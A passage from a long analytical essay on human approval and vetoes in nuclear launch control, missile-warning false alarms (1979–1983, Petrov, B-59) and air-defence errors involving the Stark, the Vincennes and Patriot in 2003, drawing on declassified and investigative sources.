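A sleeping officer cannot see what a partner is doing, so the new shifts weakened the two-person rule. SAC compensated by removing the enabling code from the centre and sending it to the crew only as part of a launch order. An officer left alone with the equipment for hours might tamper with it or force a partner to cooperate, but the missiles would not launch without a code that neither of them had.

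Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules, and that the Air Force knowingly allowed it. This is a clear example of Feaver's paradox of control. It also means that on some nights before 1977, a launch centre had neither two alert officers nor a code from outside.

With the new lock, crews could no longer launch on their own if headquarters was destroyed before sending the code, however obvious the attack. Wiesner had foreseen this dependence in Europe. SAC accepted the risk of an always failure in return for a stronger barrier against a never failure. Kennedy had made the same choice for NATO fifteen years earlier.

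### From the order to the launch

A launch order reaches the crew as an alarm and a coded message over a speaker. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, one officer reads out the characters, the other repeats them, and they check the message against authentication codes from a locked red box. These steps guard against a forged or misheard order. Each officer has a padlock on the box, so neither can reach the codes or the launch keys alone.

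Authentication depends on how secret the codes are and how secure the transmitters are. Blair reports that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could have taken over the main radio station for sending launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. The Air Force did not do the same for Minuteman crews, because a missile in a silo might not survive the delay.

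Next the crew enters the unlock code that came with the order. The code guards against officers who decide to launch without an order. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese quotes an Air Force code controller who compares enabling the missile to cocking a pistol.

Both officers must then turn their keys at the same time. The key switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both at once. In the version Wiese describes, the crew must also turn three other switches at the same moment as a key. This stops a lone officer who has obtained everything else needed to launch.

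When a crew turns its keys, it sends only a vote to launch. The missiles normally launch after a second vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post. This guards against two officers who conspire or make the same mistake. It offers much less protection against an error higher in the chain of command, because a properly coded order issued by mistake would look valid to every crew that received it.

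A crew that sees another centre vote without good reason can send an inhibit command, which puts the missiles on hold. But a disloyal or confused crew could also use this veto to block a launch that the president had ordered. According to a RAND study excerpted in the Fletcher report, the designers dealt with this by letting a second launch command, from another crew, start the countdown whatever the inhibiting crew has done. Wiese likewise writes that several centres can outvote one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch.

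The original version was flawed because the missiles did not return to their normal state after one launch command and one inhibit. They stayed primed until someone had visited every silo, and until then a single further command from a different centre would launch them. Some crews might not have known that their missiles were primed. The committee pointed out that officers would also be most "trigger happy" during this period, and it recommended an automatic reset after a short delay.

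The last layer is an aircraft that can launch the missiles by radio if the crews on the ground are dead or compromised. It guards against an "always" failure, though Blair, who served in SAC's airborne command post in the early 1970s, says nobody there had much confidence in it. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the United States might have disabled the aircraft's electronics and brought it down.

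The Air Force also has a reliability programme that screens crew members for those who might launch without an order and those who might not turn their keys when they receive one.

In daily tests, crews send the missiles the real inhibit code to make sure they can stop a launch, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016). They test the enabling mechanism with a dummy code, which moves it to just short of the armed position. If that test fails, the guidance shuts down and the missile cannot launch, so the default here favours "never".

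Crews also had a cruder way to stop a missile. Blair recalls that when instruments indicated a missile was about to launch by itself, a security team would park a truck on the silo lid and leave it in neutral. They hoped the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open.

### When only one crew votes

An officer told Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves", but Blair describes an exception in which a single vote starts a timer of at least 30 minutes. If no other crew sends an inhibit before it expires, the whole squadron of 50 missiles launches. Blair says this was still the case in 2014. The Fletcher report confirms that the feature goes back to the original design, in which one surviving centre could launch the squadron after six hours.

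The squadron thus has two forms of veto. When two crews vote, each has in effect given prior approval to the other's launch. When only one votes, the remaining crews have a timed veto, and their silence counts as consent. In a nuclear war, silence would probably mean that those crews were dead. The default would be reckless if silence usually meant that they were asleep or undecided. Suppose each of the five crews had an even chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. At least two would survive 81% of the time, and at least one 97% of the time. The timer allows a launch in the roughly 16% of cases where exactly one crew survives.

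This arrangement gives up some protection against a rogue crew. Before 1977, two officers in one centre who agreed to launch could have enabled the missiles and started the timer, and only another crew's inhibit could have stopped them. The other crews would have had at least half an hour to notice and respond, which should be enough for trained people with little else to do. Since 1977, rogue officers would also need the unlock code to enable the missiles, which ignore launch commands until they are enabled.

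### Fifty missiles out of contact

On October 23, 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes. Officials denied early reports that a power failure was the cause. In *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), an Air Force spokesman said the apparent cause was a launch centre that "didn't wait to take its turn" and transmitted in the wrong time slot.

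The fault could not have launched a missile, because a missile that receives no signal from its crews does not launch, and no one had sent an unlock code. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* makes the same point in response to suggestions that the missiles had been out of control.

The ability to launch suffered more, though not disastrously. The Washington Examiner's *50 Nuclear Missiles Drop Offline* reports that the squadron made up a ninth of the country's land-based long-range missiles. For those 45 minutes, only an aircraft could have launched the squadron's missiles, and the Federation acknowledges that nobody had readied that backup because there was no war. It argues that the outage still made no difference to deterrence, since the 50 warheads were about 3% of those ready for use. For the outage to matter, Russia would have had to be about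 to attack, know about the fault, and be willing to face 1,500 American warheads but not 1,550.

That is persuasive for a single squadron on a quiet Saturday. The cause is more troubling than the number of missiles affected, because the five launch centres exist partly to back each other up, yet a malfunction at one cut off all 50 missiles. An Air Force evaluator assured Wiese that the Minuteman system has no single point of failure, but for launching, that is true only because of the aircraft.

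The crews also lost information they needed to keep the missiles safe. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes a report that the alarms for intruders and for the separation of a warhead from its missile were offline. The crews presumably could not have sent an inhibit either, but this would have mattered only if someone with the right codes had tried to launch from the air. Security teams with television cameras had to check all 50 sites, which took several hours.

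## False missile warnings and the people who doubted them

The locks and votes that guard Minuteman missiles would not stop a launch the president ordered by mistake, for example after believing a false warning of attack. American warning computers produced false reports of attack in 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet satellite system did so in 1983. Officers doubted the reports each time, and people often cite these episodes as proof that human judgment prevented a nuclear war.

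### Launch on warning and the minutes it leaves

Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. It does this to avoid losing the missiles in its silos, whose locations the enemy knows. The United States has had this option since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. Officials often call it "launch under attack", which sounds more cautious, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War.

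The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, which argues against the policy, breaks down the 30 minutes or so before a missile from Russia would land. American sensors detect the launch within three minutes, and staff at the warning centre have another three or four to decide whether the warning is genuine. Senior officers then confer, and they brief the president for no more than a minute. The president then has at most 12 minutes to decide. A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after that decision. Apart from the officers' discussion, these steps could take about 27 minutes, which would leave about three for that discussion.

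A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time to respond. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, a military aide at the White House, to say that a warning system had detected one off Oregon. Odom said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had actually picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

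That autumn Odom advised the White House to drop launch under attack from the war plan. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that American silos were under attack, and he pointed out that the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, supported launch under attack because it would make a strike on the American silos riskier for the Soviet Union.

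An earlier defense secretary, Robert McNamara, reportedly said the country would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. President Ronald Reagan later tried to keep launch on warning as a deterrent without committing to it. His directive said that the United States would not rely on it irrevocably, but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it might be used.

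### How American officers sorted real launches from false ones

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collected the warnings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two senators after that year's alarms, describes NORAD's methods. Satellites first scanned for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars then scanned for the missile itself. Something that falsely triggers a heat sensor, such as a natural source of infrared light, is unlikely to trigger a radar as well.

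Officers at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and a backup centre in Maryland discussed doubtful signals by conference call. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 147 such calls about detections of possible threats to North America, roughly eight a month. Four times they escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The highest level was a missile attack conference that included the president, and nobody had ever convened one.

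An officer who saw eight possible attacks a month, all false, therefore had good reason to doubt the next one. Even when sensors correctly detected a launch, officers had to work out whether it was an attack. In March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

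### The test attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) explained to Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* that test data had entered the live warning system. The operations staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, and the computers had automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

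The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. They could see this because some sensors sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. According to Brown's memo, they judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD gave its assessment after eight minutes. Both times are longer than the three or four minutes in the launch-on-warning timetable.

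In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bombers prepared for takeoff and missile crews received a warning. Brown was closer to the events, but he was defending the system to the president.

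Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was already running as a test and moved "inexplicably" to the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The government built a separate test facility for $16 million so that tests would no longer run on the live system.

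Brown took comfort from a design that put human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes". That comfort was reasonable, but the officers recognized the simulation by checking the computer warning against satellites and radars, not by intuition. They would have had a much harder time if the satellites and radars had been out of order that morning.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980, a screen at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, whose own screens were clear. Even so, in less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because waiting for certainty might have left them no time to take off.

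According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first warning. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200. Soon it also listed 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: no sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. It still took 32 minutes to close the incident. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but such a conference also triggered precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

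The cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages, so their own screens stayed clear.

Engineers added a program to catch the error and ran the computers in the same configuration to find its source. On June 6 the false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The program failed to catch the warnings, but NORAD's staff immediately said they had no confidence in them.

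The military then changed the rule for bombers. SAC's duty officer had previously had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Budura (1980) says in the military talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* that SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed confidence in a warning or the sensors' own data supported it. This reduced needless alerts but meant that crews would start later in a real attack. The old rule had some justification, because crews could switch their engines off again, whereas a missile could not be recalled and launching one needed a decision from much higher up.

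Official judgments of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been "close to unleashing nuclear war". *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, said that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 the GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These statements are compatible, because bombers with their engines running are a long way from war, but Soviet officers might have seen them and responded with an alert of their own.

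Hart and Goldwater were less reassured about the opposite error. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the data, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data. Brown similarly told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real warning.

### Petrov and the five missiles

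Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from Soviet satellites. Relations with the United States were tense, and earlier that month the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner. Ground radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellite system, which had entered service that year, was meant to extend that to about 30. That night the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then another, and eventually five in all.

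In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, and near the autumn equinox the sun lined up with the satellite and the fields. High clouds over a base in Montana could then have reflected sunlight as bright as a missile's exhaust into the satellite's sensors.

Petrov had less evidence to judge by than the Americans did. The satellite seemed to be working properly, and the radars could not detect missiles until they rose over the horizon some minutes later. He reasoned that the United States would begin a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the radars showed nothing unusual. The procedures called for him to report an attack, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false before he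 could be sure.

This took courage, but it was not a veto. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a website that follows Russia's arsenal, notes that the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically. At least three more levels would have assessed it, ending with the General Staff. Petrov could advise these people, but he could not launch a missile or stop them from launching one.

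The website also disputes that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning. In its account, Soviet forces planned to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and a warning could at most have led the leadership to issue a preliminary command readying those forces. But the National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy "largely undocumented", and Blair has argued that launch on warning became central to it as the sensors improved. If the website is right, Petrov would have raised the danger by confirming the alarm, but would not have started a war by that alone. Its author concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or called the alarm real.

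Petrov's superiors investigated him afterwards, and he believed that they wanted a scapegoat for a system rushed into service. The Union of Concerned Scientists mentions two false alarms in which American warning staff lost their posts because they took eight minutes to sort out confusing data. An officer who expects such treatment has a reason to answer quickly, whether or not the answer is right.

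### Who had to agree aboard B-59

Another famous refusal came during the Cuban missile crisis and did not involve a warning system. On October 27, 1962, American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using the nuclear torpedo it carried. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, happened to be on board and helped dissuade him.

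In the popular version, Arkhipov held a veto. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that the captain and the political officer, who both favoured a launch, could normally have approved it together, but that Arkhipov's presence gave him a say as well. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the head of the submarine's radio intercept team, mentions no such rule. Orlov writes that Savitsky, the captain, ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was still under water, then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull, which suggests that a captain could decide alone.

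Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, which the National Security Archive (2022) recounts, searchlights and gunfire convinced Savitsky that war had begun, and he called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the stairway, which delayed Savitsky from going below. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed that exchange. Arkhipov described the incident publicly only once, in 1997, and left out his own part in it.

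The evidence does not settle whether the captain of B-59 needed Arkhipov's consent to fire the nuclear torpedo. If he did, B-59 is a case where requiring prior approval worked. If he didn't, Arkhipov calmly talked him out of firing, helped by a blocked stairway.

### What the escapes leave unknown

None of the alarms led to a launch, but so few cases are weak evidence that the risk was small. If the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 and Petrov's alarm were five independent events, each with the same chance p of ending in a launch, the chance that all five would end safely is (1 − p)^5. Even if p were 45%, that would happen about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard five safe outcomes cannot rule out a risk that high. The true risk was surely far lower, because there were separate sensors and several levels of decision.

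The record provides even less evidence about readiness. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right in all five cases. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so there are no real warnings to show whether the officers could tell true from false. Their rate of false blocks, in which they would have dismissed a real attack, is unknown. The lack of real attacks would also hamper testing of an AI early-warning system.

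Petrov was right that five missiles made no sense as the start of a war, but an attacker who knew that Soviet officers thought this way could have opened with a few missiles aimed at their command posts. In January 1995, when a radar detected a single rocket off Norway, Russian officers feared a similar tactic, in which a submarine had fired the rocket to blind their radars before a larger attack. Russia put its nuclear forces on full alert. It was a scientific rocket, and Norway had announced the launch in advance.

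The harm from dismissing a real warning depends on which weapons survive. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that American submarines at sea could retaliate after any first strike, so officers who disbelieved a real warning would lose missiles in silos but not the ability to respond. If so, doubting a real warning is far less harmful than believing a false one. But the submarines need someone to send them an order, and Steinbruner estimated that a small part of either arsenal could disable the other side's command system, so they might not receive one.

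Drills are the nearest substitute for the missing cases of real attack. Blair recalls practising launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. Those drills are good evidence that crews could carry out the procedure quickly, but we can infer little from them about whether the people at the warning centre would have believed a warning of a real attack in time to call for a launch.

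## The Stark, the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries of 2003

Air-defence crews, unlike the officers who check nuclear warnings, have faced real attacks as well as false alarms. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark let an Iraqi jet approach and fire on them. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they mistook for a fighter. In 2003, US Army crews supervising Patriot, a much more automated missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft.

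### A gun in stand-by

The Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, in which both countries attacked merchant ships. At about 9:09 p.m. on May 17, 1987, two Exocet missiles from an Iraqi Mirage jet hit the ship less than a minute apart and killed 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a copy of his report under a freedom of information request, with his opinions blacked out but most of a minute-by-minute chronology still readable. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* considers his investigation more authoritative than a parallel congressional one because he cross-examined everyone involved, while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

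An American radar plane reported the jet about an hour before it attacked, and at 8:15 the Stark's captain told the watch to keep a close eye on it. He went to his cabin shortly before 9:00. The ship's own radar picked up the jet at 9:01. At 9:05 the jet turned towards the Stark from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody noticed in the combat information centre, from which the crew fights the ship. The officer in charge there saw the turn at about 9:07, as the jet was launching its first missile.

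That officer had assumed the jet would pass no closer than 11 miles. This should not have reassured him, because an Exocet can travel about 38 miles. At 9:03, when the jet was still 43 miles away, a petty officer asked permission to radio the standard warning, and the officer answered, "No, wait." Meanwhile, the watch prepared to collect data for a required report on the encounter.

The delayed radio call may have mattered more than any weapon. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Iraqi pilot felt sure his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq considered any ship hostile. American officials placed the Stark at least 10 miles outside it. If the pilot didn't know the ship was an American warship, he might have turned away when told, though he may not have been listening. The Stark first called him at 9:08, after he had fired.

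Much of the equipment was not ready either. The air-search radar's automatic tracker was broken, so a sailor had to track the jet manually. One fire-control radar was in stand-by, and the crew locked the other onto the jet only seconds before the first missile hit. The ship's close-in gun, which uses radar to shoot down missiles in their last seconds of flight, was also in stand-by. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 8:50 without telling the officers and had not returned. When an ensign went to take over the weapons control console at 9:07, he had to ask the ship's second-in-command to leave the chair. A sailor armed the launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar, but nobody fired it.

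The rules did not forbid shooting first. They made each captain responsible for protecting his ship and stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". Crews were supposed to ask an unidentified aircraft who it was, then warn it, then do something to attract its attention, and they had to start early enough to finish these steps.

Switching the gun to automatic might not have saved the ship. The gun was overdue for a test firing, and a badly connected wire made it intermittently fail one of its checks. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the crew never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire. Automatic mode is also risky near busy air routes. A year later the Vincennes had its one working gun of this type in automatic mode, but with a "hold fire" setting on.

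### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers, displays and missiles, taped its data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the recordings with the crew's recollections. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and two senior officers' comments on them.

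The Vincennes detected the airliner on radar at 47 miles. About three minutes later, the crew heard it identified over the ship's internal circuits as an Iranian F-14 fighter. At 28 miles the captain, Will Rogers, told the admiral commanding American forces in the Gulf that he would shoot it down at 20 miles unless it turned away. The admiral agreed, but told him to warn it first. At 20 miles Rogers held his fire, because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions that would suggest a fighter. He decided to fire when the aircraft was about nine miles away, seven minutes after the ship detected it. All 290 people aboard the airliner died.

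| | What the recordings show | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The airliner sent only the transponder code that its control tower had assigned | It had sent a code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A rapid descent towards the ship |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from its centre line | A turn off the route into an attack position |

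The mistaken identification probably began with a real signal. To read the aircraft's transponder, an operator had set the equipment to accept replies from the area around the airport. That setting did not follow the target, so the equipment kept accepting replies from there as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, and the F-14 code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport.

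The reported descent is harder to explain. The petty officer who kept announcing it sat at a console whose readout would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure an attack is under way misperceives or rejects data that don't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a possible source in the software. Aegis had switched the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, the number another American ship, USS Sides, was using for it. The system had also given 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew told him it was descending, which was true of the Navy jet.

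Both explanations could be right, since a correct answer about the wrong aircraft could have given the crew a mistaken belief that stress then sustained. If the reused number contributed, some of the responsibility lies with the people who designed and bought the software. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues for this kind of explanation, and its cases include the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns.

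Rogers's chief adviser on air threats could have corrected the error by glancing at the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he passed on the report of a descent without checking. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The four large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time. The adviser had also left his usual post to sit beside Rogers, leaving it to an inexperienced officer. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought this had removed a double check on the information.

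Crist believed the adviser's report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the supposed descent was decisive. The crew first reported it only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The sequence of events gives Crist some support, because Rogers had declined to fire at 20 miles and the supposed descent was the most alarming news he received afterwards. But by then the aircraft was also much closer, and Rogers was running out of time to fire.

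The crew's mistake misled Crowe too. He had first announced that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The airliner also bore the burden of proof, because the crew had labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe says Rogers never received the clear evidence he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. But the crew's tests were poorly suited to producing it. The radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. The crew also aimed a fire-control radar at the plane and saw no reaction, but airliners normally carry no equipment that would detect this.

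Recent experience suggested a military aircraft. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. But airliners were much more common in the overall traffic, with at least 1,775 airline flights passing through the Oman control centre in a single week that July.

The experienced captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the aircraft climbing steadily without a fighter's emissions and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He did not say so over the radio, because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information. His silence resembles the shirking that Sagan describes, but it came from trust in another ship's equipment rather than laziness.

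### How much the Stark had changed

The Vincennes shootdown can look like an overreaction to the attack on the Stark. Crowe writes that after the Stark attack, commanders received revised rules clarifying their authority to act against hostile intent. Superiors emphasized that ships did not have to be shot at before responding. The United States also warned airlines that aircraft that ignored its ships' calls or behaved threateningly could be at risk.

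But the rules in force on the Stark already required captains not to absorb a first attack. Judging by the published parts of both sets of rules, the revision changed the emphasis more than the basic authority to fire. Other events had also made crews more ready to fire. In April 1988 an American frigate struck an Iranian mine, and American and Iranian forces then fought in the same waters. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the July 4 weekend.

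The revised rules do not explain why the Vincennes's crew thought the aircraft was a descending F-14. The captain of the Sides operated under the same command and came to the opposite view. The attack on the Stark probably made captains more willing to fire on an aircraft they believed was attacking, but the investigation does not show that Rogers would have held his fire under the old rules. Crowe's list of the main pressures on Rogers includes the gunboats, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time, but not the Stark.

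### How Patriot took friendly aircraft for missiles

Patriot is a ground-based system whose radar and computers track aircraft and missiles and direct interceptors at them. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize the shot before the system fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

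Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where friendly aircraft are common and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because those engagements were too fast and complex for people to control step by step. Hawley thinks the Army came away overconfident. It then reduced its crews' training and experience.

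Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore thought it was heading for them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer classified targets by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic request to identify themselves. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

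The Tornado did not answer because its identification equipment had failed, probably from a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. A simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified it, but the battery had not loaded those codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

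Commanders then wanted a second check before anything was fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later in the war, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

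Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not stopping the engagement. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. He does not say how long they had to intervene, but after launch they had only the interceptor's flight time.

### Trust in a system that was usually right

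The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

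Trusting Patriot was riskier than it seemed because there were far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. The system shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But it engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. A crew could rightly believe that the system almost never misidentified a friendly aircraft and still be wrong to trust it when it identified a target. The same applies to any alarm for a rare event: even if its error rate is low, a large share of its alarms can be false.

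The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. A general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control. He had described these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he recalls an Army investigator telling him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

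His remedy is expertise, which takes long practice with difficult and misleading cases. Army training had instead emphasized what an Army board called "rote drills". After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications. But as of 2017 the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

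### What stricter approval would have cost

The crews had good reasons to act quickly. The Ministry of Defence found that those who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules for self-defence, and waiting could have killed them if the aircraft had been a missile. The coalition had also feared that some missiles might carry chemical warheads. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

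After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and gave every firing decision to its own controllers. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley says the change in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done. Hawley still favours near-automatic operation against large salvos, which could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot.

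Some remedies would have reduced mistakes without slowing the response to a real missile. The British inquiry called for tighter classification criteria, and its reviewing commander recommended checking each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry concluded that a working encrypted identification signal would have stopped the Patriot system from classifying the Tornado as a missile, so the crew would have had no decision to make.

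### Which veto each crew had

On the Stark, the default was to do nothing, and the weapons needed approval to fire. This led to an always failure because the officers who could have given it did not recognize the attack until the first missile was on its way.

The Vincennes also required prior approval, and Rogers obtained the admiral's agreement in addition to deciding himself. But both men relied on the same false report of an F-14, so the second approval added little protection. The admiral's staff had airline schedules in their operations office but had not plotted them in the room where they followed the battle. This false approval led to a never failure.

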